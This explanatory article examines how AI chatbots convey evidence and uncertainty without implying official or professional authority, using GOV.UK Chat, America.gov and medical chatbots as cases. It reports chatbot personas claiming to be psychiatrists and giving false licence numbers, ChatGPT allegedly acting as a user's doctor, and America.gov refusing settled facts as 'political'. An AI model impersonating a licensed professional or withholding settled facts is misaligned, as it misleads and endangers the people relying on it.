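# How AI systems can present evidence and uncertainty without implying official authority

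## What it means for an AI answer to carry authority

Large language models are computer programs that generate text in response to requests. People use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT to ask about benefits, medicines, the law and the news. The replies are written in polished prose like that of an official publication from a ministry or clinic, though usually no such institution has endorsed them. Designers, researchers and lawmakers have therefore looked for ways for an answer to show its evidence and uncertainty without implying authority that the system lacks.

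An invented case shows the difference. Suppose that a country pays a housing allowance, and that a woman who receives it has just found part-time work. She asks a chatbot whether she will lose the allowance. It might reply:

> No. You will keep your housing allowance as long as you work fewer than 18 hours a week.

Or, on the same information:

> Probably not. The Housing Office's guide for claimants, updated in March, sets the limit at 18 hours a week. There is an exception for people who left another job in the past six months, but I don't know whether that applies to you. The Office makes the decision, so it's best to check with them before you start.

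The flat reply is right for most claimants but badly wrong for anyone who recently resigned, and such a person would have no way of noticing. The longer reply lets her notice, but she has to read four sentences, think about her own history and perhaps make a phone call.

"Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the stated confidence of a claim, like "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but". A hedge applies to one claim, while an accuracy warning is a standing notice that the system can make mistakes and would appear unchanged beneath either reply. The "I" in "I don't know" is a human-like cue, a feature that makes a system seem like a person, as small talk and warmth do. Here it usefully marks a gap in the system's information, but it also suggests that a person has looked into the case.

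### Office, licence and knowledge

The claimant could ask three people her question. A caseworker at the Housing Office has official authority, the standing that comes from speaking on behalf of a government or other institution that is accountable for what is said. A welfare lawyer has professional authority, the standing that comes from being licensed to give advice. A neighbour who has claimed the allowance for ten years and knows the guide by heart has neither, but may still have epistemic authority, which means that she is much better placed than the claimant to know about the subject and the claimant believes her for that reason.

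A text can suggest any of these through its publisher, its vocabulary or its tone. The unhedged reply looks like an official ruling if it appears on the Housing Office's website, under its crest. It sounds like the lawyer if it cites a section number and includes the phrase "in your circumstances I would advise". Even without these cues, its certainty suggests that it comes from someone who knows the answer.

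Scholars of conversation describe this last effect by distinguishing epistemic status, a speaker's right or access to know something, from epistemic stance, how certain the speaker sounds. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* to study what happens when a user disputes a model's answer. They built 2,310 scenarios in which a simulated user objected in one of six ways. Some objections disputed the claim ("That's completely false"), some its grounds, and others the model's standing ("You're not qualified to advise on this"). Fourteen models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 32,340 replies, which another language model sorted into categories.

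The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and soothed or sided with the user in 85%. A third of the replies contained an apology, but most of those still kept the claim. When the user had asked for advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source 28% of the time, rising to 57% for health and 49% for law, compared with 6% for questions of fact. So these models gave up professional authority fairly readily but seldom gave up epistemic authority. The 65% figure is rough because two human coders agreed on that label in only 69% of a sample, and the study did not grade whether a model was right to keep its claim.

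### Why smooth wording is weak evidence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model by adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts very large amounts of existing text. They then train it further on the kinds of reply that people or automatic graders prefer, which can make it sound more certain than its accuracy justifies.

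A language model gets a great deal right because true statements leave strong patterns in its training text. But "fewer than 18 hours" and "fewer than 16 hours" are equally good English, so a model that lacks the right figure can still write a fluent sentence with a wrong one. People who have not checked a rule often show it through a vague phrase or a misused term, and readers have learned to notice these signs. Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare human and machine judgment in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They use "epistemia" to describe a situation in which systems produce fluent, convincing answers without the processes by which people normally form, test and revise beliefs.

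The answers can still be reliable. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliably passing on information, which models can approximate, from having a reflective grasp of why a claim is true. Many systems also check claims by searching or running a calculation, but the final sentence is about as polished whether they checked or not.

Retrieval is one way to tie a reply to something outside the model. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model generates its answer from them. With retrieval, a chatbot could name the Housing Office's guide and the month it was last updated. The software might still fetch last year's guide, or the model might misstate what the right page says, but a reader who can see the source has some chance of catching either error.

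### Confidence and reliance

Whether "probably" was the right word depends on how often the system's answers are correct when it uses that word. A system is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it marks a hundred answers "80% sure", about eighty should be correct. Calibration alone doesn't make answers useful, because a system that tossed a coin to answer every yes-or-no question and reported 50% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

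How the reader uses the answer is a separate matter. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, underreliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose the 18-hour rule holds for nine claimants in ten and the tenth falls under the exception. If all ten believe the unqualified reply, one overrelies on it. If a stern warning leads all ten to reject it, nine underrely. A general warning can only shift people from one error to the other. Stating the exception works better because the tenth claimant can then tell that the rule doesn't apply to her.

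Both replies concern a rule that somebody could look up. Setting "some sources" against "others" on the 18-hour limit would therefore be false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A fair answer sets out more than one position when the question is contested, such as whether a state ought to pay a housing allowance to people in work. Informed people disagree on such questions because of their values or because the evidence is incomplete.

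### Whether a reliable system can be an epistemic authority

In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the philosophical debate about whom to believe and how completely, Jäger (2022) distinguishes the authority people believe a source has from the authority it actually has. On his fullest definition, a source is an authority for someone who correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help them towards knowledge or understanding, thanks to its substantially better position on the subject. A source that is right 80% of the time is therefore not an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A source can also lose its authority. For example, a patient should stop deferring to a trusted doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day.

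The standard account also requires an authority to have knowledge. Knowledge involves belief, and on most accounts language models have no beliefs. In 2025, Rico Hauswald proposed a revised account, in which deferring to a system means treating its outputs as indicators of truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the view they suggest. Such deference is reasonable if the outputs are reliably related to the facts.

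Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that the proposal would make a tree's rings an epistemic authority on the tree's age. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against the proposal on two grounds. Language models may be "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing talk without regard for its truth, and they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the title why there should not be reliable bullshit machines. The question is fair, since a thermometer has no regard for truth either, and people sensibly believe its readings. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Part of this dispute is over what deserves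 to be called an expert or an authority. It matters more to the claimant whether the system is reliable and, if it is, what she should do with its answer.

There are two main positions on that practical question. The first is preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds this view, drawing on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) formulates a version for AI systems in order to test it. The best argument for preemption is based on track records. If a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a reader on 70%, with unrelated errors, they will disagree on about 34 of every hundred questions, and the system will be right on 27 of those. A reader who always adopts the system's answer will get 90 right. A reader who backs her own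 judgment in a random half of the disagreements, because her reasons feel like extra information, will get about 80 right.

The rival total evidence view treats the system's verdict as one weighty reason among others. Its defenders can reply that a reader doesn't have to choose at random which disagreements to override the system in. Suppose that in four of the 34 disagreements she knows something the system never received, such as a recent resignation, and that she is right in three of those four. If she overrides the system only in those four, she scores 92. Jäger reports a more formal argument by Katherine Dormandy. Let *a* be the fact that the authority believes a claim *p*, and let *r* be an independent reason of the reader's own in favour of *p*. Then Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) is higher than Pr(*p* | *a*), so a reader who sets *r* aside has less support for *p* than she could have.

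One preemptionist reply is that the authority has probably weighed *r* already, so the reader would count it twice. With a chatbot, if *r* is a fact about the reader's own life, this depends largely on whether she typed it in. Constantin and Grundmann give another reply. When an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing, they say that the matter has left the astronomer's domain, because the layperson's method is at least as good. Jäger finds it odd that, on this view, an astronomer whose prediction came true would also lose authority over everyone who saw the comet.

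Lange thinks that the standard objections to preemption grow stronger when the authority is a machine. A good statistical record encourages users to assume that the system has already considered whatever they know. A doctor who adopts a diagnosis without learning which features drove it gives up her own reasons and gets none in exchange. And AI systems lack what he calls failure markers, such as hesitation and self-doubt, by which people spot a human expert out of their depth. (Some chatbots do now hedge, but a hedge works as a failure marker only if it turns up more often when the answer is wrong.)

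Lange's own rule is to defer by default and to withhold or revisit deference in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system; there is evidence of bias or recurring errors; a comparably reliable authority disagrees; or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account. This rule gives the same result as preemption except in those four situations, which a reader can recognize only if the answer includes relevant information. The flat reply about the allowance includes none. The longer one names a source whose scope and date she can check, states an exception she can compare with her own case, and points to an office that might disagree. It still tells her nothing about recurring errors, for which she would need a published record of the system's performance. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify for this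 default trust, and that narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

### Belief without office

Even a chatbot that did qualify, and was right about the housing allowance in 99 cases out of 100, could not grant the allowance. Jäger gives the example of a fire chief, who receives the power to command because she knows about fires. Her knowledge is a reason to give her the post, but the power comes from the post, so a retired firefighter who knows more than she does cannot order anyone out of a building. Similarly, a caseworker's decision stands until somebody overturns it, even if the caseworker misread the guide.

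An official statement has people who answer for it. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it. On this view, machines cannot assert or testify because they cannot bear responsibility, and their outputs justify belief only when one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strict as an account of justified belief, since a long run of correct answers is some evidence that the next will be correct, even if nobody vouches for it. But it fits official authority well, because the purpose of making a statement official is to have someone vouch for it.

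Schools show how much is involved in vouching for an answer. A teacher who marks an answer wrong has training and certification and can explain the mark, and the pupil can ask another teacher or appeal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, observe that students now ask AI systems whether they have understood a topic and what to study next, and act on the replies. The systems thus have epistemic authority in practice, but without certification, review or appeal. An institution could supply what is missing by accepting responsibility for a system's answers. It could also display its crest on the page while disclaiming the answers, and a claimant who saw only the flat reply would not know which it had done.

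## The British and American government chatbots

The British and American governments both now run chatbots under their own names. GOV.UK Chat, which officially launched in May 2026, answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services in the British government's phone app. America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026, does a similar job for American federal services. The government's name gives each chatbot official authority before users read its answers. The designers therefore have to persuade users that these answers may be wrong and are not rulings.

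### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built GOV.UK Chat. The fullest public account of how it works is GDS's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, which covers the version in a four-week pilot.

When a user types a question such as "How can I apply for free childcare?", software first scans it for patterns like an email address, a phone number or a 16-digit card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. Otherwise, a language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the pilot) sorts the question into a category, which determines the kind of response.

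If GOV.UK guidance might answer the question, the chatbot next searches for relevant passages. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. GDS removed documents that were likely to contain personal data or were otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot, which left about 100,000. Software split these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, and an embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The same model converts the user's question, and a search finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The index updates whenever somebody publishes or changes a page, which reduces the risk of answers based on outdated guidance.

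Claude then drafts an answer from the question and the retrieved passages. It is instructed to ignore its training data, but it can't do so fully because its command of English comes from that training. GDS uses another language model to screen the draft for advice, tone, language and quality. Users see only drafts that pass, with links to the source pages and a reminder to check the answer.

Any of these steps can introduce an error. For example, the software splits pages at their headings, so an exception under its own heading may never reach the model that drafts the answer. A model that screens for tone and quality would be unlikely to detect the omission.

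GDS writes in the record that the tool "does not replace official advice or decision-making processes". The record offers no route of appeal because, according to GDS, the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance. But in the same record GDS promises "quick, personalised answers" and guidance tailored to the user's circumstances, which is more than a summary. Someone who reads about an income limit on a page has to compare it with their own income, but a tool whose reply begins "No, you do not need to" has already made that comparison for them, which is a large part of a caseworker's job.

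### The pilots and the GOV.UK brand

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, which GDS credits to its data scientists and better underlying models.

Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, rating an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. GDS explains that many of the answers that failed this strict test addressed only part of the question. Such omissions can still be harmful. The flat reply about the housing allowance would have failed this way because it left out an exception.

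The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% figure applies to the questions it answers, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get accurate answers, nine get inaccurate ones and 12 get no answer. The same reminder accompanies both accurate and inaccurate answers. GDS reports that its scores are in line with industry benchmarks and that GOV.UK Chat beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. Outsiders can't easily repeat that comparison, because GDS has kept its test questions private.

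In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the service useful and 64% were satisfied, but GDS analysed only 45 responses, so these percentages seem to represent 33 and 29 people. Across the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the system into giving inappropriate replies, and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them.

User satisfaction is easier to measure than how users judge the risk of error. In 2024, after an earlier trial, GDS reported that some users dismissed the risk because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. This makes an accuracy warning unusually difficult, because some people feel they can ignore it when they trust the institution that issues it.

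GDS has changed the chatbot since then. New users now see three short messages that explain what the chatbot is for, encourage them to double-check its answers and describe how GDS uses their conversations. Each answer links to the GOV.UK pages it is based on so that users can check it. The chatbot can also ask a clarifying question when the user's wording is ambiguous. GDS added this feature because some people in the web pilot had phrased questions in ways that the system couldn't answer with confidence.

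GDS reported that participants expected accuracy warnings and appreciated the links, but they may not have opened them. The 2026 report includes no figure for how many users still gave more weight to the brand than to the warning. Of the three changes, clarifying questions seem the most promising because they don't depend on the user doubting the answer.

### Tests by tax specialists

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organisation that explains tax to people on low incomes, asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail.

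In one good answer, the British chatbot told a user who asked about £5,000 of bank interest that people must register for a tax return if their savings income is over £10,000, and that £5,000 was below this. It added that other factors could still require a return and encouraged the user to check them.

LITRG asked the chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and it wrongly replied that none would arise. Such a gift generally counts as a sale at market value for tax purposes. A landlord who bought a flat for £150,000 and gives it to his sister when it is worth £250,000 has a gain of £100,000 and may owe tax on it, although he has received no money. Restricting the system to official pages did not prevent the mistake, and a reader who saw a plain "no" would have had little reason to follow the links.

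The most instructive of the three concerned the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. People whose total taxable income is over £35,000 have to pay it back. LITRG posed as someone with a pension of £33,000 and asked, "do I need to give you back my heating payment?" The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is correct for someone with no other income, but a pensioner who also receives £3,000 in rent is over the limit. The reply then suggested checking whether total income was above the threshold and linked to the right guidance. LITRG is concerned that many people will read only the first line.

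LITRG phrased the question as an ordinary claimant might, with "you" meaning the government. Someone who asks that way will probably take the answer as the government's too. A better first line could help such a reader much more than an accuracy warning on the opening screen. "No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" has the same number of words as the chatbot's sentence. The system could also have asked whether the pension was the user's only income, but GDS introduced clarifying questions for ambiguous wording. This question was worded clearly enough but left out a fact that the user had no reason to think relevant.

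The first lines of an answer may soon matter more, because GDS is considering a design that shows them while the model is still writing the rest. It is considering this because answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when it simulated faster ones. GDS would have to rework some of its safeguards, since the checking model currently reads a complete draft before the user sees any of it.

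LITRG thought accuracy on its tax questions was below 90%, but it published no score and said its sample was much smaller than GDS's. The two findings could both be right, since accuracy on tax may be lower than the average across all topics. A separate figure for tax would be more useful to a taxpayer than the overall figure. LITRG advises users to read the whole reply, follow the links and take screenshots, and reminds them that they are still responsible for complying with tax law. Someone who relies on a wrong answer from the government's own app could still face a penalty.

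GDS's case for the design depends on what people would do otherwise. Government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, and some pilot users said the chatbot had saved them a call. A single answer can draw on several pages that a user would otherwise have to find and combine. In early testing, people found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, and about as good as its search box. If it refused every question whose answer might have an exception, many people would presumably ask a commercial chatbot instead, which by GDS's measure is less accurate on these subjects. This is a reasonable argument for offering the service, but it doesn't justify putting the answer before the condition it depends on.

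### America.gov's changing answers

The White House makes bolder claims for America.gov. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes two of them from the site: "Every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources", and "The accuracy of our answers is never influenced by third parties." The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies, operates the site. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built it using Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The site encourages people to include details such as their state and relevant dates, because the more specific they are, "the better we answer", where "we" can only mean the government.

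Like its British counterpart, the American chatbot states that it does not give advice. Scribner's outlet, Axios, tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing for a child's future. The reply began by declining to give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some common ways to invest, including the government's own Trump Accounts.

On launch day the chatbot repeatedly contradicted President Donald Trump, according to the Associated Press article *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements* (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026). Trump has falsely claimed ever since he lost the 2020 election to Joe Biden that fraud decided it. The chatbot replied that official federal sources did not show widespread fraud changing the outcome. On climate change, which Trump has called a hoax, it cited federal pages that attribute recent warming largely to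 human emissions. On a third term for Trump, it cited the constitutional limit of two elections, noted that voters had already elected him twice and added, "I am not giving legal advice."

Like the longer reply about the housing allowance, several of these replies attribute the claim to a source, so readers can see whose evidence it is. But readers also see where the answer appears. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, posted a screenshot of the statement that Biden had won. He called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Schiff was joking, but the joke works only because a government chatbot's words count, in some sense, as the government's.

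The refusals began within hours. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the Associated Press asked again about the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a jury had convicted him. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tracked the chatbot's responses to a question about grocery prices through the day. In the morning, it cited official statistics showing that prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025, contrary to Trump's claim. It refused the question in the afternoon but was answering similar questions again by the evening.

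At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz (2026) asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election and received another refusal: "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." A colleague in Arkansas asked and was told that Biden had won 306 electoral votes and Trump 232. By the time Lotz's article, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like those of the first day. The Straits Times reported that, also on 30 September, the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in 2020 but firmly rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

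The White House responded in a statement that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable federal information. It did not say whether anyone had changed the political answers. Fortune carried the Associated Press story under a headline that began *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) and went on to blame the White House for the refusals, but the reporters had not identified who or what was responsible.

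### Possible causes of the refusals

Lotz collected several explanations from specialists. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggested three innocent ones. If a chatbot's system prompt, the developers' standing instructions that users normally don't see, rules out political commentary, a question about an election result may be a borderline case, and chance may decide whether the model answers. Gemini and Grok might also treat the same question differently. Finally, the site stores some replies for up to two hours and reuses them, so a user may receive an answer that predates a change. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might be the cause but said the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

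Chance explains well why two colleagues got different answers on the same morning, but less well why refusals to several different questions appeared during the launch event, after a run of embarrassing answers. An edit to the instructions would fit that timing, but there would have to have been more than one, because the answers returned by evening and the refusals came back the next morning. The available observations can't show which explanation is right, because reporters mostly asked each question once or a few times. A better test would be to ask the site the same question a hundred times an hour. If the instructions stayed the same and the question was borderline, the share of refusals should stay roughly level. A sudden jump from 5% to 95% would suggest an edit.

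Refusing political questions on a site about public services is defensible. People come to replace a Social Security card or compare Medicare plans, and a government that uses such a site to comment on politics can easily abuse it. The site's rules exclude campaign and party information. GOV.UK Chat also declines questions that government guidance doesn't cover.

The refusals were a problem because they covered a settled fact. The winner of a presidential election is a matter of public record, and the federal government publishes the electoral votes. Calling the result "political commentary" treats it as contested. As with false balance, a reader may infer that the answer is in doubt, even though the chatbot presents no second view, because the refusal is official. A reply that gave the electoral votes with a link, and declined to discuss anything further, would have kept the site out of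 politics with less risk of casting doubt on the result.

### Whether official sources are correct

Both governments offer official sources as a reason for trust, but how good a reason this is depends on the subject. The British government sets the income limit for the winter fuel payment, so its current rules are almost conclusive evidence of what the limit is. No government decides whether grocery prices have risen or whether a vaccine is safe, so an official page on such questions can be mistaken like any other report.

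Official sources can also conflict. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 to rebrand the Department of Defense as the Department of War, but when the Associated Press asked about the Pentagon, the chatbot called it the headquarters of the Department of Defense. The president also made a claim about grocery prices that Bureau of Labor Statistics figures contradicted. The chatbot followed the bureau, which was the right choice because the bureau collects the prices. But a rule to use official sources doesn't rank a statistical table above a president's speech. That ranking came from something in the retrieval, the instructions or the models' training that the public can't see.

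Health is the hardest case for America.gov. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found some answers right and some wrong. Gounder points out that the health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

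The Trump administration has issued health advice that the evidence does not support. PBS's *RFK Jr says the Trump administration is following gold standard science* gives several examples. In September 2025, on weak or no evidence, Trump told pregnant women not to take acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol. He also repeated the long-disproven link between vaccines and autism, and described his view as a hunch. The CDC has since revised its web page on autism and vaccines in a way that departs from the evidence. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some are producing their own guidance.

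A chatbot that retrieved such a page and summarised it faithfully would be using the promised sources but would still mislead the reader. Automated checks might also miss the error. One quality GDS measures is groundedness, or how well an answer matches the retrieved text, and a faithful summary of a wrong page would count as grounded.

A government chatbot can also contradict an official by drawing on official records. Trump had claimed that the United States required 72 injections for children. When Legum asked America.gov about this, the chatbot replied that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians and does not require the injections. It added that CDC materials described protection against 14 diseases before the age of two, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. According to an early analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by The Straits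 Times, America.gov's answers generally relied on government records even when these contradicted the administration. Years of statistics and guidance from civil servants are hard to rewrite quickly, which gives the site some protection from its owners, but only while those pages remain available and the chatbot continues to quote them.

### Who can change the answers

Civil servants who edit a GOV.UK page change what GOV.UK Chat retrieves, and readers can see the new page. The GDS team can change the instructions, question categories and checks, which are less visible from outside. Anthropic's models also affect the answers, and GDS chooses which models to use. The transparency record lists the models, describes the steps and identifies the post responsible for the system, the Director of Products and Services. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so its staff can investigate a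 complaint about a particular reply. These arrangements let outsiders ask specific questions, but they do not make anyone answerable for an individual answer as a caseworker's office is for a decision.

It is harder to know whom to ask about America.gov. Federal agencies write the pages, GSA operates the site, a White House team built it and two companies supply the models. The site does not prominently identify those models. GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot told Lotz it could not share its internal instructions. The promise that third parties never influence the accuracy of the answers does not cover the government, which has the strongest interest in answers about its own record. A dated public log of changes to the instructions would address much of this. If one had existed on 29 September, reporters could have checked whether anyone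 had edited the rule on political questions while the president was speaking.

Trump promotes America.gov as a convenience. Legum quotes him on the "endless maze" of government websites and more than 10,000 forms that the site is supposed to spare people. By its own count, the site turns 29,000 websites into one, and it requires no account. These are real benefits, especially for people who don't know which agency handles their problem. They also make the site's mistakes and refusals more important, because someone who uses only America.gov may never see the original page.

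Both governments want their systems to do more than answer questions. GDS is experimenting with AI that completes tasks for users. It is also working on a way to pass users to a department's own staff, because some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their records. This would let the pensioner with £3,000 in rent reach someone with the authority to settle the matter. In the United States, Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that Trump signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with America.gov. By early 2027 the site is due to let people complete forms, applications and renewals. A wrong answer about eligibility could then end up on a form that the user submits to the government.

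## Medical answers and the appearance of a licensed professional

GOV.UK Chat and America.gov get their official authority from the government's name on the page. General chatbots such as ChatGPT don't carry a clinic's name, but their answers to medical questions can still sound as though a doctor wrote them.

### How an answer can sound like a clinician

A man might tell a chatbot that he has felt dizzy for a week. The chatbot could use clinical terms, such as "orthostatic hypotension" for a fall in blood pressure on standing. It could ask about his medicines and sleep, one question at a time, then reassure him and give him a plan with doses and a review date. The chatbot would not have claimed to be licensed, and a well-informed friend might do some of these things, but most people have experienced all of them together only when seeing a doctor.

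A company or a user can give a chatbot a title or a named persona. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested something close to this with 1,059 adults in Germany. Everyone read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, but some believed it came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others from a human scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". On a seven-point scale, readers rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. The experiment can't separate the effect of the title from the effect of being human, but even without a title, the chatbot got most of the trust that readers gave the professor.

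Some chatbot personas explicitly claim to be licensed. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) concerns Character.AI, a site where users create chatbot characters. A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad and empty. Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment and, when he asked about a licence, gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

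White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reported that characters on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. On some sites, the reporter first had to create the doctor by writing a description. A user who does that presumably knows the doctor is fictional, but one who finds a ready-made psychiatrist through a search box has less reason to think so.

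Scott Winters, an American pastor, used ordinary ChatGPT with no doctor persona. He sued OpenAI in July 2026, and this account comes from the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026). In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb, and the chatbot listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. Four months later he asked about a prostate test, and it interpreted the result, asked whether it was his and offered to develop a treatment plan. It later told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and encouraged him to keep resting in a recliner. In July 2025 blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him, and according to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause. These are one side's allegations, but they show how a chatbot could gradually take on a doctor's role without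 calling itself a doctor.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Winters's lawyers say that ChatGPT included fewer disclaimers as his conversations grew longer. Disclaimers have also become rarer from one generation of models to the next. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They based the questions on common internet searches, with 100 in each of five categories: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They asked each question three times, between February and April 2025.

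The study counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated outright that the model was not a medical professional, for example "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Telling the reader to see a doctor did not count. By this definition, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave none.

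The decline is real, but the 2022 rate of about 26% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly from its answers on mental health. The model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of those answers, which account for 16 of the 26 percentage points. It did so in only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety, such as whether two drugs were safe together. Rates also differed widely between companies. Among models from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 2.5%.

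Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, and report that the share of outputs with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average doesn't fit their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The rates they list for the four 2025 models average about 10%, so disclaimers for images probably fell less than they report.

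The researchers accessed the models through the developer interface, so the count leaves out any notice that a company's app displays around the chat. ChatGPT's app, for instance, warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes. That warning is about accuracy, whereas the disappearing sentences were about professional standing. The newest models in the count are also nearly two years old.

### Laws against implied licences

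California has tried to stop AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. State law already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain professional titles, which in medicine include "physician", "Dr." and "M.D." The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, extends those bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also forbids any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

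The board that licenses the relevant profession enforces the law and can ask a court for an injunction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes the bill as clarifying that existing bans cover AI companies.

AB 489 names no design features. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reads the law broadly in *The AI Doctor Is Out*, suggesting that professional terminology and even conversational tone could imply a licence. This is doubtful for tone, because the law covers only a "term, letter, or phrase". The phrase "In my years of practice" would presumably violate it, but "Your symptoms are consistent with dysautonomia" probably would not, since a health website could print the same sentence. AB 489 would therefore be hard to apply to much of what allegedly made ChatGPT seem like a doctor to Winters.

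The boards have made modest preparations so far. The California Board of Psychology used its *Legislative Advisory* to tell the profession about the new rules. Staff at the Medical Board of California planned a newsletter item and, if needed, a code for tracking complaints (*Legislative Analysis*, 2025). No board appears to have announced an enforcement action yet.

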